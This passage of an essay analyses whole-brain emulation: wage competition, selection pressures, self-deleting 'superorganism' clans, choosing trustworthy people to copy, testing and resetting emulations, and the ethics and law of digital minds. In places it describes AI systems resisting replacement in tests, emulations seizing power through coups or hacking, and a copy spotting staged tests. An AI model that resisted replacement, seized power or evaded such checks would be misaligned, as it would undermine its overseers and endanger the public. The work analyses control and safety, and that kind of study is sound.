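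A ban on editing certain regions would be easier to write than to make effective. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating movement circuits that run alongside circuits for emotion and self-control, and Wilt and colleagues explain that the current may spread to those circuits too. An edit meant only to improve Ruth's memory for scans could similarly affect her conscience. Developers would have to test for that even if they followed every rule, and an employer competing with less careful rivals would be tempted to skip the test.

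## Competition among emulated workers who can be copied

Competition can push employers to skip safety tests to keep up with their rivals. It would also shape a population of unedited emulations, because it would affect who gets copied and how often. The safety case depends on copying decent people, but investors who pay for copies will look for people who earn a good return.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of a computer

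In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her husband and her paintings, so the copy will start with only her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires it to earn enough to pay for its computer and its other needs. If lawyers earn much more than that, the copy can start life in debt and repay the investor for its hardware.

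The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and to the one after that. Each new lawyer competes with the others and lowers the wage slightly. Let $w(N)$ be the hourly wage when $N$ lawyers are working, and $c$ the cost of running one more copy at the lowest standard of living she would accept. Copying pays as long as $w(N) > c$, so it continues until

$$w(N) = c.$$

Suppose the wage is \$100 an hour when there are 1,000 lawyers and falls with the square root of their number, so that $w(N) = 100\sqrt{1{,}000/N}$. If a copy costs \$10 an hour to run, copying stops at 100,000 lawyers, when the wage has fallen to \$10, a tenth of what it was. Together the lawyers then earn \$1 million an hour, ten times as much as the original 1,000 did. Biological lawyers face the same wage and can't live on it. Hanson thought most people could still be better off if they owned shares in the businesses that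 financed the copies, but someone who had only a salary would be worse off.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a slightly fuller formula. The wage for a job falls to

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + e,$$

where $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training one emulation, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $e$ is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training that costs \$1 million adds only \$10 per worker if 100,000 copies share it. Talent would also stop earning much of a premium, because a brilliant lawyer costs no more to copy than a mediocre one. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

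In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have had their brains scanned and programmers have found 1,000 useful adjustments. In *Book review* (2016), Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and someone who appears to be Hanson guessed in reply that 10% would be typical. These estimates assume cheap hardware. At today's prices, $c$ would be far above any lawyer's salary, so nobody would make a second copy.

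### What happens when the assumptions fail

The result requires that anyone may copy a willing worker, that many owners compete, and that some capable people are willing.

If a government allowed only 10,000 emulated lawyers, the wage in the example would stay at about \$32 an hour. Each copy would earn \$22 an hour more than it cost to run, and whoever controlled the permits would collect the difference.

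A *copy clan* (all the emulations descended from one scan) could also restrict its own numbers. If one clan contained every competent contract lawyer, it would make the largest profit with 25,000 copies at \$20 an hour. But an equally good second clan could undercut it, which is why Hanson's formula mentions only two competitors. The clans might agree not to undercut each other, though that would be hard to sustain in secret. A discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes a contract in which a clan pays for its members' training and takes a fixed share of their wages, so that no copy can accept bare subsistence. One participant asked how anyone would maintain such contracts. He also imagined the terror of being the best in the world at something and having to stay the best to survive, since no employer has an economic reason to copy the second-best.

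Most people would refuse to be copied on these terms, but that might not matter, because copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole profession. If no good lawyer is willing, investors can lend money to willing people from other professions while they learn law. Wages would stay high only if nearly every capable person refused and nobody copied people by force. The earliest scans will probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers will have to accept that too.

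The argument also depends on workers multiplying faster than the resources they use. *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* objects that emulations with good automation could surround the sun with solar collectors, and that ordinary economics can't be safely extended to a world with such enormous new resources. A boom like this could keep wages high for a time, but probably not forever, because it would also produce more computers, and each new computer could run another worker.

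### How quickly one kind of person could take over

Copying passes on a person's values much more reliably than having children does. Hanson therefore expects natural selection to strongly shape human values again, after a few centuries in which the world has changed too quickly for selection to keep up.

The *replicator equation* describes this kind of selection. If a fraction $x_i$ of the population is of type $i$, and that type multiplies at rate $f_i$, then

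$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j.$$

A type's share grows if the type multiplies faster than the average $\bar f$, and shrinks if it multiplies more slowly. A type can therefore become rarer even while its numbers grow.

Suppose 1% of emulations are willing to work without holidays, and this lets them multiply 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. Their ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so they reach half the population when $1.1^n = 99$, which takes about 48 rounds. The change is easy to miss at first, since they are still only 9% of the population after 24 rounds. They go from half to 99% in another 48 rounds.

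| Advantage per round | Rounds to go from 1% to half | Rounds to go from one in a million to half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 462 | 1,388 |
| 10% | 48 | 145 |
| 50% | 11 | 34 |
| Three times as fast | 4 | 13 |

The last column shows that a type that starts out 10,000 times rarer needs only about three times as many rounds, so rarity is little protection. With human generations of 25 years, 48 rounds would take 1,200 years, but a clan that could copy itself every month would complete them in four years.

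These figures assume that the advantage stays the same as the type becomes more common, but it might shrink. A client who has already consulted one copy might pay more for a second opinion from someone different, and Hanson expects a lack of diversity to be a handicap in creative work. Several types could then survive together. The equation also doesn't apply to emulations who live on their investments rather than compete for work. They could live comfortably for a long time as a shrinking share of the population.

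Hanson expects selection to favour people whose choices bring their lineage the highest financial return in the long run, and who spend nothing on "frills" that don't contribute to it. He doesn't think the most eager copiers would necessarily win, because those who make copies that can't pay their way would be numerous for a while and then run out of money. Investors could speed up this selection by lending to people with the most extreme and pliable values. He also expects the winners to be relaxed about death, and willing to make a copy for a risky venture that would probably fail.

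Competition would also favor some good traits. If lenders refuse to lend to a whole clan after one of its members defaults on purpose, honest clans will do better than dishonest ones. But this only rewards honesty that lenders can observe. A clan's concern for biological people who have nothing to sell would not help it compete, so selection would slowly remove that concern.

### Clans whose members accept deletion

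Shulman argued in 2010 that the most successful clans would be *superorganisms*, whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the clan's goals. He argues first that a clan could save a member at her most productive, as Salamon also suggested, then start a copy from that file for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

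Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes how an emulation could spend every day on holiday while its employer made a thousand copies each morning, worked them for 24 hours, and deleted them. Every copy would remember a life of constant leisure, even though 99.9% of the workforce would be working at any moment. Hanson calls copies made for a short task "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, at a half to a third of the usual cost.

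In a subsistence economy, workers who accept deletion would outcompete those who refuse it. Suppose Ruth's clan refuses. Each Ruth works 12 hours a day but needs her computer for all 24, so if the computer costs \$10 an hour, she has to charge \$20 for each hour of work. A rival called Anna accepts deletion, so her copies can spend nearly all their running time working and charge not much more than \$10. Once there are enough Annas to do all the work, no Ruth who depends on wages can pay for her hardware.

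Deletion would also keep the clan united, because frequent restarts limit how far members drift apart. Members could then trust each other without courts. For example, a clan that had found a better way to educate its members could profit by limiting its numbers. A less united clan would need patents and police to stop individual members from making cheap copies of themselves.

Shulman doesn't assume that these attitudes must be innate. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might not see deletion as death if another copy carried on. Others might see it as death and accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Clans could start from such people and strengthen these attitudes through training.

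A country could ban all this, but it might then fall behind one that didn't. Shulman assumes that an economy run by emulations could double in size every few weeks, so even a short delay could leave the more cautious country too weak to defend itself. Caplan, in a list of criticisms on Econlib (2016), thinks zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would make growth much slower than this, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. If he is right, the cautious country would have years to respond and would face much less pressure to abandon its rules.

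Shulman gives the example of a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism might treat it as a routine loss because it could replace its members once it built new hardware. The example probably exaggerates the danger, since such a war would probably also destroy the factories and power stations that survivors need. But deterrence depends on each side fearing its losses, and a superorganism would fear them less.

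The same loyalty could make the world safer or more dangerous. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person and replace them before their opinions changed. It could also assign an observer to every resident. Shulman notes that the government could use these copies to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, to protect a liberal constitution, or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

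Two rival governments could inspect each other by each contributing copies to a joint team that watched both countries for treaty violations. The team could send only short, public messages, and its members would regularly return to their saved states, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. If enough countries joined, the system would become a *singleton*, a single decision-making body that no rival could oppose.

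Copies also share blind spots, which would be dangerous in a police force. Someone who found an argument or a trick that worked on one officer could use it on all of them. Restarting the officers would restore their loyalty, but they would still have the same weakness.

### Hanson's objections to superorganisms

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are harder to achieve than Shulman supposes. Teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, but nations achieve much less, and the world less still. A clan may not be able to store values separately from the rest of the mind. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and detecting and removing the differences could take substantial resources.

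A clan could avoid this by always restarting from one version of its founder. But then it would lose much of what its members learned, because there may be no way to merge the experience of a tax lawyer and a divorce lawyer into one brain. The version that is best on average could be worse at every job than a specialist in that job. Hanson also suspects that evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as is useful, so that making them more loyal would reduce something else, such as mental agility.

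Hanson's most important objection is that property and contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Before a copy is made, the original can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Clans need property rights anyway to stop other clans from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying those rights within the clan would cost little more. Hanson concludes that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours, but nowhere near the size of a civilisation.

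There are some good replies in Shulman's favor. A clan could keep a hundred specialist versions, each restarted from its own file, and lose only a little unity. History is also an imperfect guide to loyalty, because no firm or nation has ever been able to employ a million copies of one person. Most importantly, contracts need someone to enforce them. Courts can do this within a country, but no court can make two hostile governments keep their promises, and Shulman expects superorganisms to matter most in war and treaties.

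The two agree more than they seem to. In Hanson's world, most workers are still short-lived copies who accept their own end, because those who refuse are more expensive. He thinks they would do this under a contract and with ordinary human loyalties, not out of devotion to the clan. His version is less dangerous, since people who merely keep a bargain won't necessarily fight a war for their clan. Hanson seems to have the better argument about size, at least within countries with working courts.

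### Whether the winners' lives would be worth living

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked whether competition might eventually remove everything people value about life while intelligence and technology continued to advance. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more mental tasks to specialised modules because the modules are more efficient. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with each other, perhaps none of them conscious. In another, the workers are still people, but they do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that humour, play and dance may have survived in human evolution partly because they show off qualities that are hard to fake. An employer who can test many copies of a worker doesn't need such signals to judge her abilities.

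Selection among unedited emulations can only favor kinds of people who already exist, so it might fill the world with the hardest workers alive today, who would still get bored and laugh. To remove laughter or consciousness, someone would have to replace parts of the brain, and competition would give clans a reason to try. Shulman warns that if a risky alteration makes workers more productive, clans close to subsistence may have to adopt it or disappear.

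Hanson thinks a world of emulations would still be worth having. Its workers' wages would barely cover their hardware, but they wouldn't suffer hunger, sickness or dirt. They could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places and retire by running slowly, which costs very little. He expects them to be talented and conscientious, many of them married and religious, and to have work that is at least fairly interesting. He points out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago.

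Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better about a child's poverty after hearing that it was historically normal. Hanson also claims on his book's website that most emulations would think it good to be an emulation. This could well be true, but it is weak evidence that their lives would be good, because investors would choose people who value life even when it is hard, and people who found the life unbearable would soon have no copies left.

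Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson's, makes the larger criticism that Hanson's workers are too human. He expects most emulations to be slaves in practice, with little personality. He argues that people feel little sympathy for things that aren't human, so the law wouldn't protect emulations. Their creators would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. They could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to learn how much the person could do, then threaten all the other copies with pain unless they performed equally well. They would also choose docile people, who are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them, as he explains in *Robin's Turing Test* on Bet On It.

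In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting that docile or tortured workers do best in modern jobs. He had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of his book. Caplan judged the claims on them 80% wrong, while Hanson counted 63%, or 31% without the disagreements about whether emulations would be robot-like. Most of their dispute is therefore about what kind of worker is most productive.

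Hanson has better evidence about ordinary modern work, but modern employers can't legally torture anyone, so we can't tell from their practices whether torture would be profitable. Caplan's example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did excellent work while fearing execution. But Caplan also accepted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. Emulated slaves running at very high speeds would also be hard to supervise, and Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries.

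Caplan regards his prediction as good news, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious and thinks biological people would be rich and safe. If he is wrong about consciousness, the outcome he predicts would be an atrocity. The prediction is also less reassuring about safety than he suggests, because docile workers do what their owner wants, and the owner may want something terrible.

Caplan thinks emulations would endanger biological people if they are not docile, because they would live through millennia in one calendar year. He calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single year would be about 40%. This assumes about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with generations of 25 years, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson replies that emulations would depend on the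 same courts and banks as humans, and that robbing one group of owners would threaten everyone else's property. That might keep the chance per generation well below 0.5%, but at these speeds it would have to be extremely low to protect people for a lifetime.

### Copying limits, guaranteed incomes and a singleton

The most direct remedy is to limit copying, which would keep wages above subsistence and could also stop selection. In the earlier example, a regulator could cancel the 10% advantage of the workers who never take holidays by blocking one in every eleven of their copies. But the regulator would have to identify these workers, and a trait such as indifference to strangers is much harder to measure than a refusal to take holidays.

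Hanson thinks a minimum wage for emulations would encourage slavery. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he cites Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which grew when land was plentiful and free workers could have demanded high wages. If an emulation costs \$10 a year to run but the legal minimum wage is \$100, anyone who secretly runs a stolen copy makes \$90 a year. If inspectors catch 1% of these owners each year, the fine must exceed \$9,000 per copy to remove the profit. Hanson would instead let wages fall to near subsistence, so that owning slaves would earn almost nothing.

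This assumes that a slave produces no more than a free worker. If Caplan is right that threats make people work harder, slavery could be profitable even at subsistence wages, and free workers would have given up their higher incomes without getting much protection. Inspection would be fairly easy at first, because an emulation that needs thousands of high-end chips is hard to hide, but it would become much harder if the same emulation ran on hardware that fits on a desk.

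A minimum wage has similar effects to a quota. In the lawyers' market, a minimum of \$32 an hour would leave work for about 10,000 copies. A guaranteed income fails if anyone can create new recipients. If every emulation received \$15 a year and cost \$10 a year to run, a clan could make a million idle copies and collect a surplus of \$5 million a year. The government could instead pay a fixed amount to each clan, or require anyone who makes a copy to deposit enough money to support it. At 5% interest, a copy that costs \$10 a year would need a deposit of \$200. The deposit would protect the copy from destitution but make illegal copies more tempting.

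Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, with the revenue going to people who lost their wages. He warned that a ban might only delay the transition until hardware was cheaper, which would make it more sudden and give the first emulations a larger advantage. A tax high enough to change much would also drive clans to countries without one.

A singleton could apply one rule everywhere, so no country would lose by being careful. Bostrom argued in his 2004 paper that, under some conditions, only global coordination could stop evolution from eliminating what people value. Shulman thinks emulations would make a singleton easier to create, which reduces the danger from unrestrained competition but increases the danger of permanent rule by someone with bad values. The singleton would also have to watch nearly every powerful computer. If it made a serious mistake about what to preserve, no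 rival society would exist to show that another way was possible. Shulman therefore suggests shaping the first emulations carefully, before competition can change them.

### If other AI does the work more cheaply

*The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. Hanson's 1994 essay expected the upload era to end once human-level AI could do the work at a competitive cost. De novo AI has since advanced a long way, and existing language models can already draft contracts. If a suitable AI costs $c_A$ to run for an hour of work and an emulation costs $c_E$, competition pushes the wage down to the smaller of the two:

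$$w = \min(c_A, c_E).$$

If the AI is cheaper, the emulated lawyer can't earn enough to pay for her computer, even if she lives modestly. Investors won't lend her the money for a copy, so the population explosion never starts. A few emulations might still exist because they had savings or because clients would pay more for someone they trusted. They would face much less pressure to become workaholics, since working harder wouldn't let them catch up with a machine that cost a thousandth as much.

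The argument about wages would still apply to biological workers. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machines of any kind. At first they do only a few jobs and make human labour more valuable, but eventually they can replace human workers, and wages fall. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed about this too, and that humans could still live well above subsistence while intelligent machines earned only enough to subsist. To do so, humans would have to own something other than their labour.

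Selection would also continue. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applies the superorganism argument to any software that people can copy and that can do human work. An AI company wouldn't have to search for rare people who accept deletion, because it already starts and stops copies of its models all the time. Some models have resisted replacement in tests, but developers can train against that and sell the versions that cooperate.

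Building emulations first would therefore only postpone this competition. Clans near subsistence would have a strong reason to develop cheaper AI themselves, and any clan that refused could lose its customers to one that developed it.

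## Choosing who is emulated and keeping them in check

Someone has to decide whose brain to scan before competition can act on a population of emulations. People often choose judges and presidents badly, but a bad judge does limited damage because she hears only so many cases and other judges can overturn her decisions. If the first emulation is easily flattered, every copy of her will be too, including the copies who check the others' work. The copies wouldn't grow old and retire, and together they might run a country's laboratories, courts and power stations, which would give them more power than any person has ever held.

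### One person or several

The simplest plan is to find one exceptionally trustworthy person and copy only her. The selectors could spend years investigating her, and her copies would work together easily, at least on goals that aren't selfish. But every copy would share any flaw the selectors missed.

Scanning several people spreads the risk, but that reduces the danger only if one bad emulation can't do much harm alone. Suppose each person who passes the selection has an independent 10% chance of abusing great power, and copies of one person always behave alike. If nine different people share control and a disaster requires a majority of them to go bad, its probability is

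$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{9-k} \approx 0.0009.$$

| What a disaster requires | Nine copies of one person | Nine different people | Nine different people with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bad member | 10% | 61% | 63% |
| A bad majority | 10% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nine bad members | 10% | one in a billion | 5% |

The top row applies to anything an emulation could do alone, such as releasing a virus or copying herself onto other computers. Nine different people with such powers are far more dangerous than one. A varied group is safer only under rules that prevent any member from acting alone, and those rules slow the group's response in an emergency.

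The last column includes a 5% chance of a fault that doesn't depend on who was chosen, such as a wrong update rule in the software that runs all nine. With the same chance included, the risk from nine copies of one person would be 14.5%, so choosing different people still lowers the risk. But adding a hundred more people wouldn't bring it below 5%.

An election would make the choice more legitimate and expose candidates to public scrutiny, but it favours people who want power and are good at campaigning. A random draw doesn't favour them, but it gives a cruel person the same chance as a kind one. The ancient Athenians filled most offices by lot, though they elected their generals. They also screened officials before they took office, audited them afterwards, and usually limited them to one year in the job.

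Selectors could combine these methods by screening a large pool of candidates and then drawing nine of them by lot. This would also make infiltration difficult, because a plotter who got one loyal follower into a pool of 1,000 would have only a 0.9% chance of that follower being scanned.

### Evidence that someone is trustworthy

A long record of honest dealing is good evidence that a candidate can be trusted, but most of it comes from dealings with equals who could object. Selectors would learn more from occasions when the candidate had power over someone who couldn't complain, such as a patient with dementia. Having given up power voluntarily is also a good sign, though not a conclusive one, since the Roman dictator Sulla did so after having many of his enemies killed.

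Personality tests are less useful when candidates badly want to pass. Suppose 20% of candidates would abuse power, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the others. Then about 2.7% of those who pass would abuse power. If instead the job attracts ambitious people, so that half the candidates would abuse power, and they prepare so well that the test catches only half of them, about 36% of those who pass would abuse power.

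Who applies for a job seems to depend on what people expect from it. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had Indian university students roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where corruption is rare. If the public expects the first emulations to become rich and immortal, the selectors should worry about who volunteers.

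### Whether power changes people or reveals them

If power only reveals what people are already like, selectors need to examine each candidate's character more closely. But if power changes people, even a perfect judgement of someone's character could stop being accurate once they have power.

Much of the best-known research on how power affects people is weak. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but recordings later showed that the organisers had encouraged the guards to be tough. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked students to recall either having power over someone or being under someone's power, then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who recalled having power drew an E that looked backwards to other people, compared with 12% of the others. But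 when Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated an experiment from that paper at about 20 universities and online for *Many Labs 3*, they found no effect of power.

Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), volunteers divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders made more of these choices if they had more followers or more options. A second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but they still became more corrupt with power, which suggests that power does change people. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone, a hormone whose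 effects an emulation's programmers would have to set.

On the other hand, *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) found that a sense of power was associated with more selfish behaviour only among people who saw being moral as less central to who they were. This is closer to the view that power reveals character.

Accountability can also keep people honest. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than those who couldn't. If an emulation's record of honesty came partly from accountability, she might become less honest once nobody could dismiss her.

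None of these studies comes close to an emulation's situation. The games lasted hours at most and involved small sums, and the mayors still had to answer to courts. Researchers could study an emulation much more directly by starting 200 copies from the same file, leading half of them to believe they controlled a government, and comparing their behaviour with that of the other half. Because the copies start out identical, the difference would show how power affects that particular person. Nobody can run this experiment on a biological candidate, but it would require deceiving the copies about their whole situation.

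### Who would do the choosing

The people who own the scanner may not want to choose impartially who is emulated. A company founder could scan himself, and a president could choose a loyal general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because it could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup has always needed. They worry about AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

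Emulations would fit this argument well, because an army copied from one devoted follower would have no reluctant conscripts. Salamon also warned that a single clan of uploads could take over by hacking. Secret loyalties might be harder to find in an emulation than in a language model, because auditors can search a model's training data for signs of tampering but have no such record of a person's childhood. However, an owner would have less control over an emulation's values than a developer has over a model's. If a president scanned an honest general, every copy might refuse the same illegal order.

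Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends making it more likely that the people with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. Davidson and colleagues suggest more specific protections, including rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the most powerful systems for more than one group. For emulation, this would mean that the people who select a candidate should not also control the saved files, because they could then hold a fair selection in public and secretly start copies of someone else.

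### Checks that software makes possible

Testers can find fairly rare weaknesses in an emulation by restarting it from the same saved file for each test. Suppose Ruth, the surgeon from earlier sections, would accept a bribe in one out of every 100 ways of offering it. If testers make 300 varied offers, they have a 95% chance of seeing her accept at least one. Shulman suggests combining staged situations like these with direct observation of the emulation's software. But testers can only stage temptations they think of, and Ruth might notice that a situation is fake.

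A fresh copy of Ruth could judge other decisions as well as proposed edits. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an institution that wanted to keep its original values could consult a completely reset emulation about each important decision. Since Ruth's answer may depend on how people explain the problem to her, the institution could brief several copies in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the others, and then have them all discuss the problem. The paper also proposes a majority vote among copies with slightly different experiences. The vote would remove random drift, but not a blind spot that Ruth has always had.

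Some jobs require knowledge that takes months to acquire and that a reset would erase. Copies with less experience of the job could supervise these workers and stop a catastrophic decision, even if they didn't understand everything the workers did. Developers could also restrict each worker to a narrow task, so that no copy has the knowledge or access to do much damage. But a worker with good character can refuse to do harm only if she knows enough to recognize it. If she sees only one step in making a vaccine, she can't tell whether the other steps turn it into a weapon.

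Emulations of different people could also watch each other. In Shulman's joint inspection teams, every member can examine what the team sees and has a separate way to alert the outside world, so a dishonest member would have to silence all the others. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that digital inspectors could search private computers, report any crime, and then discard their memories of everything else. This would protect privacy, but nobody could later question an inspector about what she had missed.

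These methods preserve bad values as well as good ones. If people in 1800 could have consulted the same trusted judges forever, many of those judges would still be defending slavery. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that stable institutions with poorly chosen, inflexible values could threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. An extremely cautious institution might even ban any reasoning that could change its members' values, which would end progress in moral philosophy.

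### Treating a person as a system to be tested

Most of these checks would be gravely wrong if done to a biological person. Police are not allowed to lock up an innocent surgeon, fake her family's death to see how she reacts, and then erase her memory. An emulation might be able to suffer as much as the surgeon.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, develop this objection through the story of Emma, the composite emulation mentioned earlier. Her developers fake her escape into the real world and offer her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They make her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. For office work, they start her in a state where she thinks she has just napped after a nice vacation. By the time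 they first release her to consumers, one stage of this process alone has lasted about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities, and denies her any political voice. The company would also have to show that it hadn't harmed her in ways humans can't experience or imagine.

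A careful copy of one person might avoid some of this. Emma starts out as an incoherent average of thousands of brains, and her developers have to build up her mind and values by trial and error. Ruth's copy would start with a working mind and her own values, so nobody would need to frighten her into being kind. If she needed brainwashing, she would already have failed as a safe emulation. But the checks on her would still involve several of the other wrongs. Staging temptations means deceiving her, limiting her to certain roles means confining her, and resetting her frequently means destroying copies.

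Bradley and Saad think companies would be unlikely to pay to compensate Emma for the harm by giving her a lot of pleasure, just as most farmers don't pay to give their animals happy lives. Doing so also wouldn't erase the wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by saying he had once supported her pay rise. And giving one copy a pleasant life does nothing for another copy that the developers have already deleted.

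A company might also say that mistreating emulations is the lesser evil, because a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. They allow that the ethics of races are difficult. Their reply is also less convincing if one rival would race regardless. But a company making the lesser-evil argument would need evidence about its rivals and about how much safety each test added.

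Doubts about consciousness don't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma's interests mattering about as much as a human's. Since she has so many long-lived copies, even a 1% chance would imply enormous expected harm. Bradley and Saad recommend delay until people know how to make such minds safe and treat them well, though they don't claim that doing both is impossible.

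Developers could make the conflict less severe by asking Ruth to agree in advance to secret tests, as some police officers do. Psychologists sometimes ask volunteers for similar consent when an experiment may mislead them. Ruth would then know that any bribe might be a test, which would make the tests much less deceptive and discourage a dishonest copy from accepting a real bribe. But the tests would also be less informative, because testers couldn't tell whether she refused out of honesty or suspicion.

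The people running the tests could store copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping the saved states of early AIs and compensating them later, when society no longer needs such strict safety measures. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem of wrongful destruction, partly because someone would have to guarantee that nobody ever destroyed them. Still, storage seems clearly better than deletion if the tests are unavoidable.

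### Consent to the scan, the copies and the work

In most countries, a person can't legally consent to being killed, so technicians could face a homicide charge for scanning a healthy volunteer as long as scanning destroys the brain. They might be able to scan only people who had just died, or dying people in places that allow assisted death. That would greatly shrink the pool of candidates. Many would be old or ill, some would have diseased brains, and they might volunteer mainly to survive, whether or not they cared about making AI safe.

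Nobody could tell the first volunteer what being an emulation is like. She could still make an informed choice, as early astronauts did, by understanding which risks were unknown. But people who join medical experiments can normally withdraw, and an emulation who regretted the scan would have no body to go back to. Before the scan, developers should at least promise to pause or permanently stop her if she asks, and give someone independent the power to enforce that promise.

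It is less clear whether Ruth's consent binds her copies. Each copy remembers agreeing, so she may feel bound by the promise. But she is the one who has to live with it, and her wishes may have changed since. Developers could ask each copy again, but they could easily manipulate the answer, for example by saving Ruth on the day she felt most enthusiastic and starting every copy from that file. Each copy would then consent sincerely because she hadn't had time to change her mind.

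Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it, but that consent doesn't reliably protect it. One unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agree to their treatment. Consent is even weaker protection when developers engineer it. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's imaginary conscious spacecraft, which is designed to want to plunge into the sun for science. Emma's developers couldn't defend their treatment of her by saying she agreed to it, because they have to shape her values before she can agree to anything, and she can't give informed consent to treatment that depends on deceiving her.

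Ruth avoids part of this problem because her own life shaped her values before any developer had an interest in them. This is one of the better ethical arguments for copying a real adult instead of designing a willing worker. The argument holds only if developers don't later edit her to make her more agreeable.

### What legal standing would change

Gizmodo noted that, without preparation, the law might treat an emulation as a non-person whom anyone could edit destructively. This would be dangerous for everyone else too, because an emulation with no rights can't refuse an illegal order without risking deletion, and no court would hear her complaint about her owner. Those who fear that a small group could use emulations to seize power therefore have a practical reason to give emulations some legal protection.

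Full human rights would create a different problem. If Ruth's copy had them, an unwanted reset might count as assault or even killing, and inspectors might need a warrant to read her simulated brain. The law would have to say which checks she could accept as a condition of holding power, and which nobody could impose on her. A reasonable starting point would be to link the checks to the job. For example, a copy who controls a power station could agree to frequent tests and monitoring until she resigned. Safety would still require some limits on copying and self-modification after that.

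Bradley and Saad suggest legal protections and a tax on developers that rises with the evidence that a system's interests matter and with how badly its treatment would wrong it if they do. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child protection services, because an owner could imprison or abuse a digital mind inside a computer without anyone noticing. They also think related copies may need to share some rights and responsibilities. For example, if one copy of Ruth commits fraud, a court might let the victims claim money that her clan holds in common, even if it couldn't justly imprison the other copies.

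Even if emulations are persons, giving every copy a vote would let the owner of the largest data centre choose the government. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, governments must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Governments could give each clan, meaning all the copies of one person, a single vote, but then two copies who had lived apart for fifty years would have to share it.

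## Using emulated researchers to speed up AI safety work

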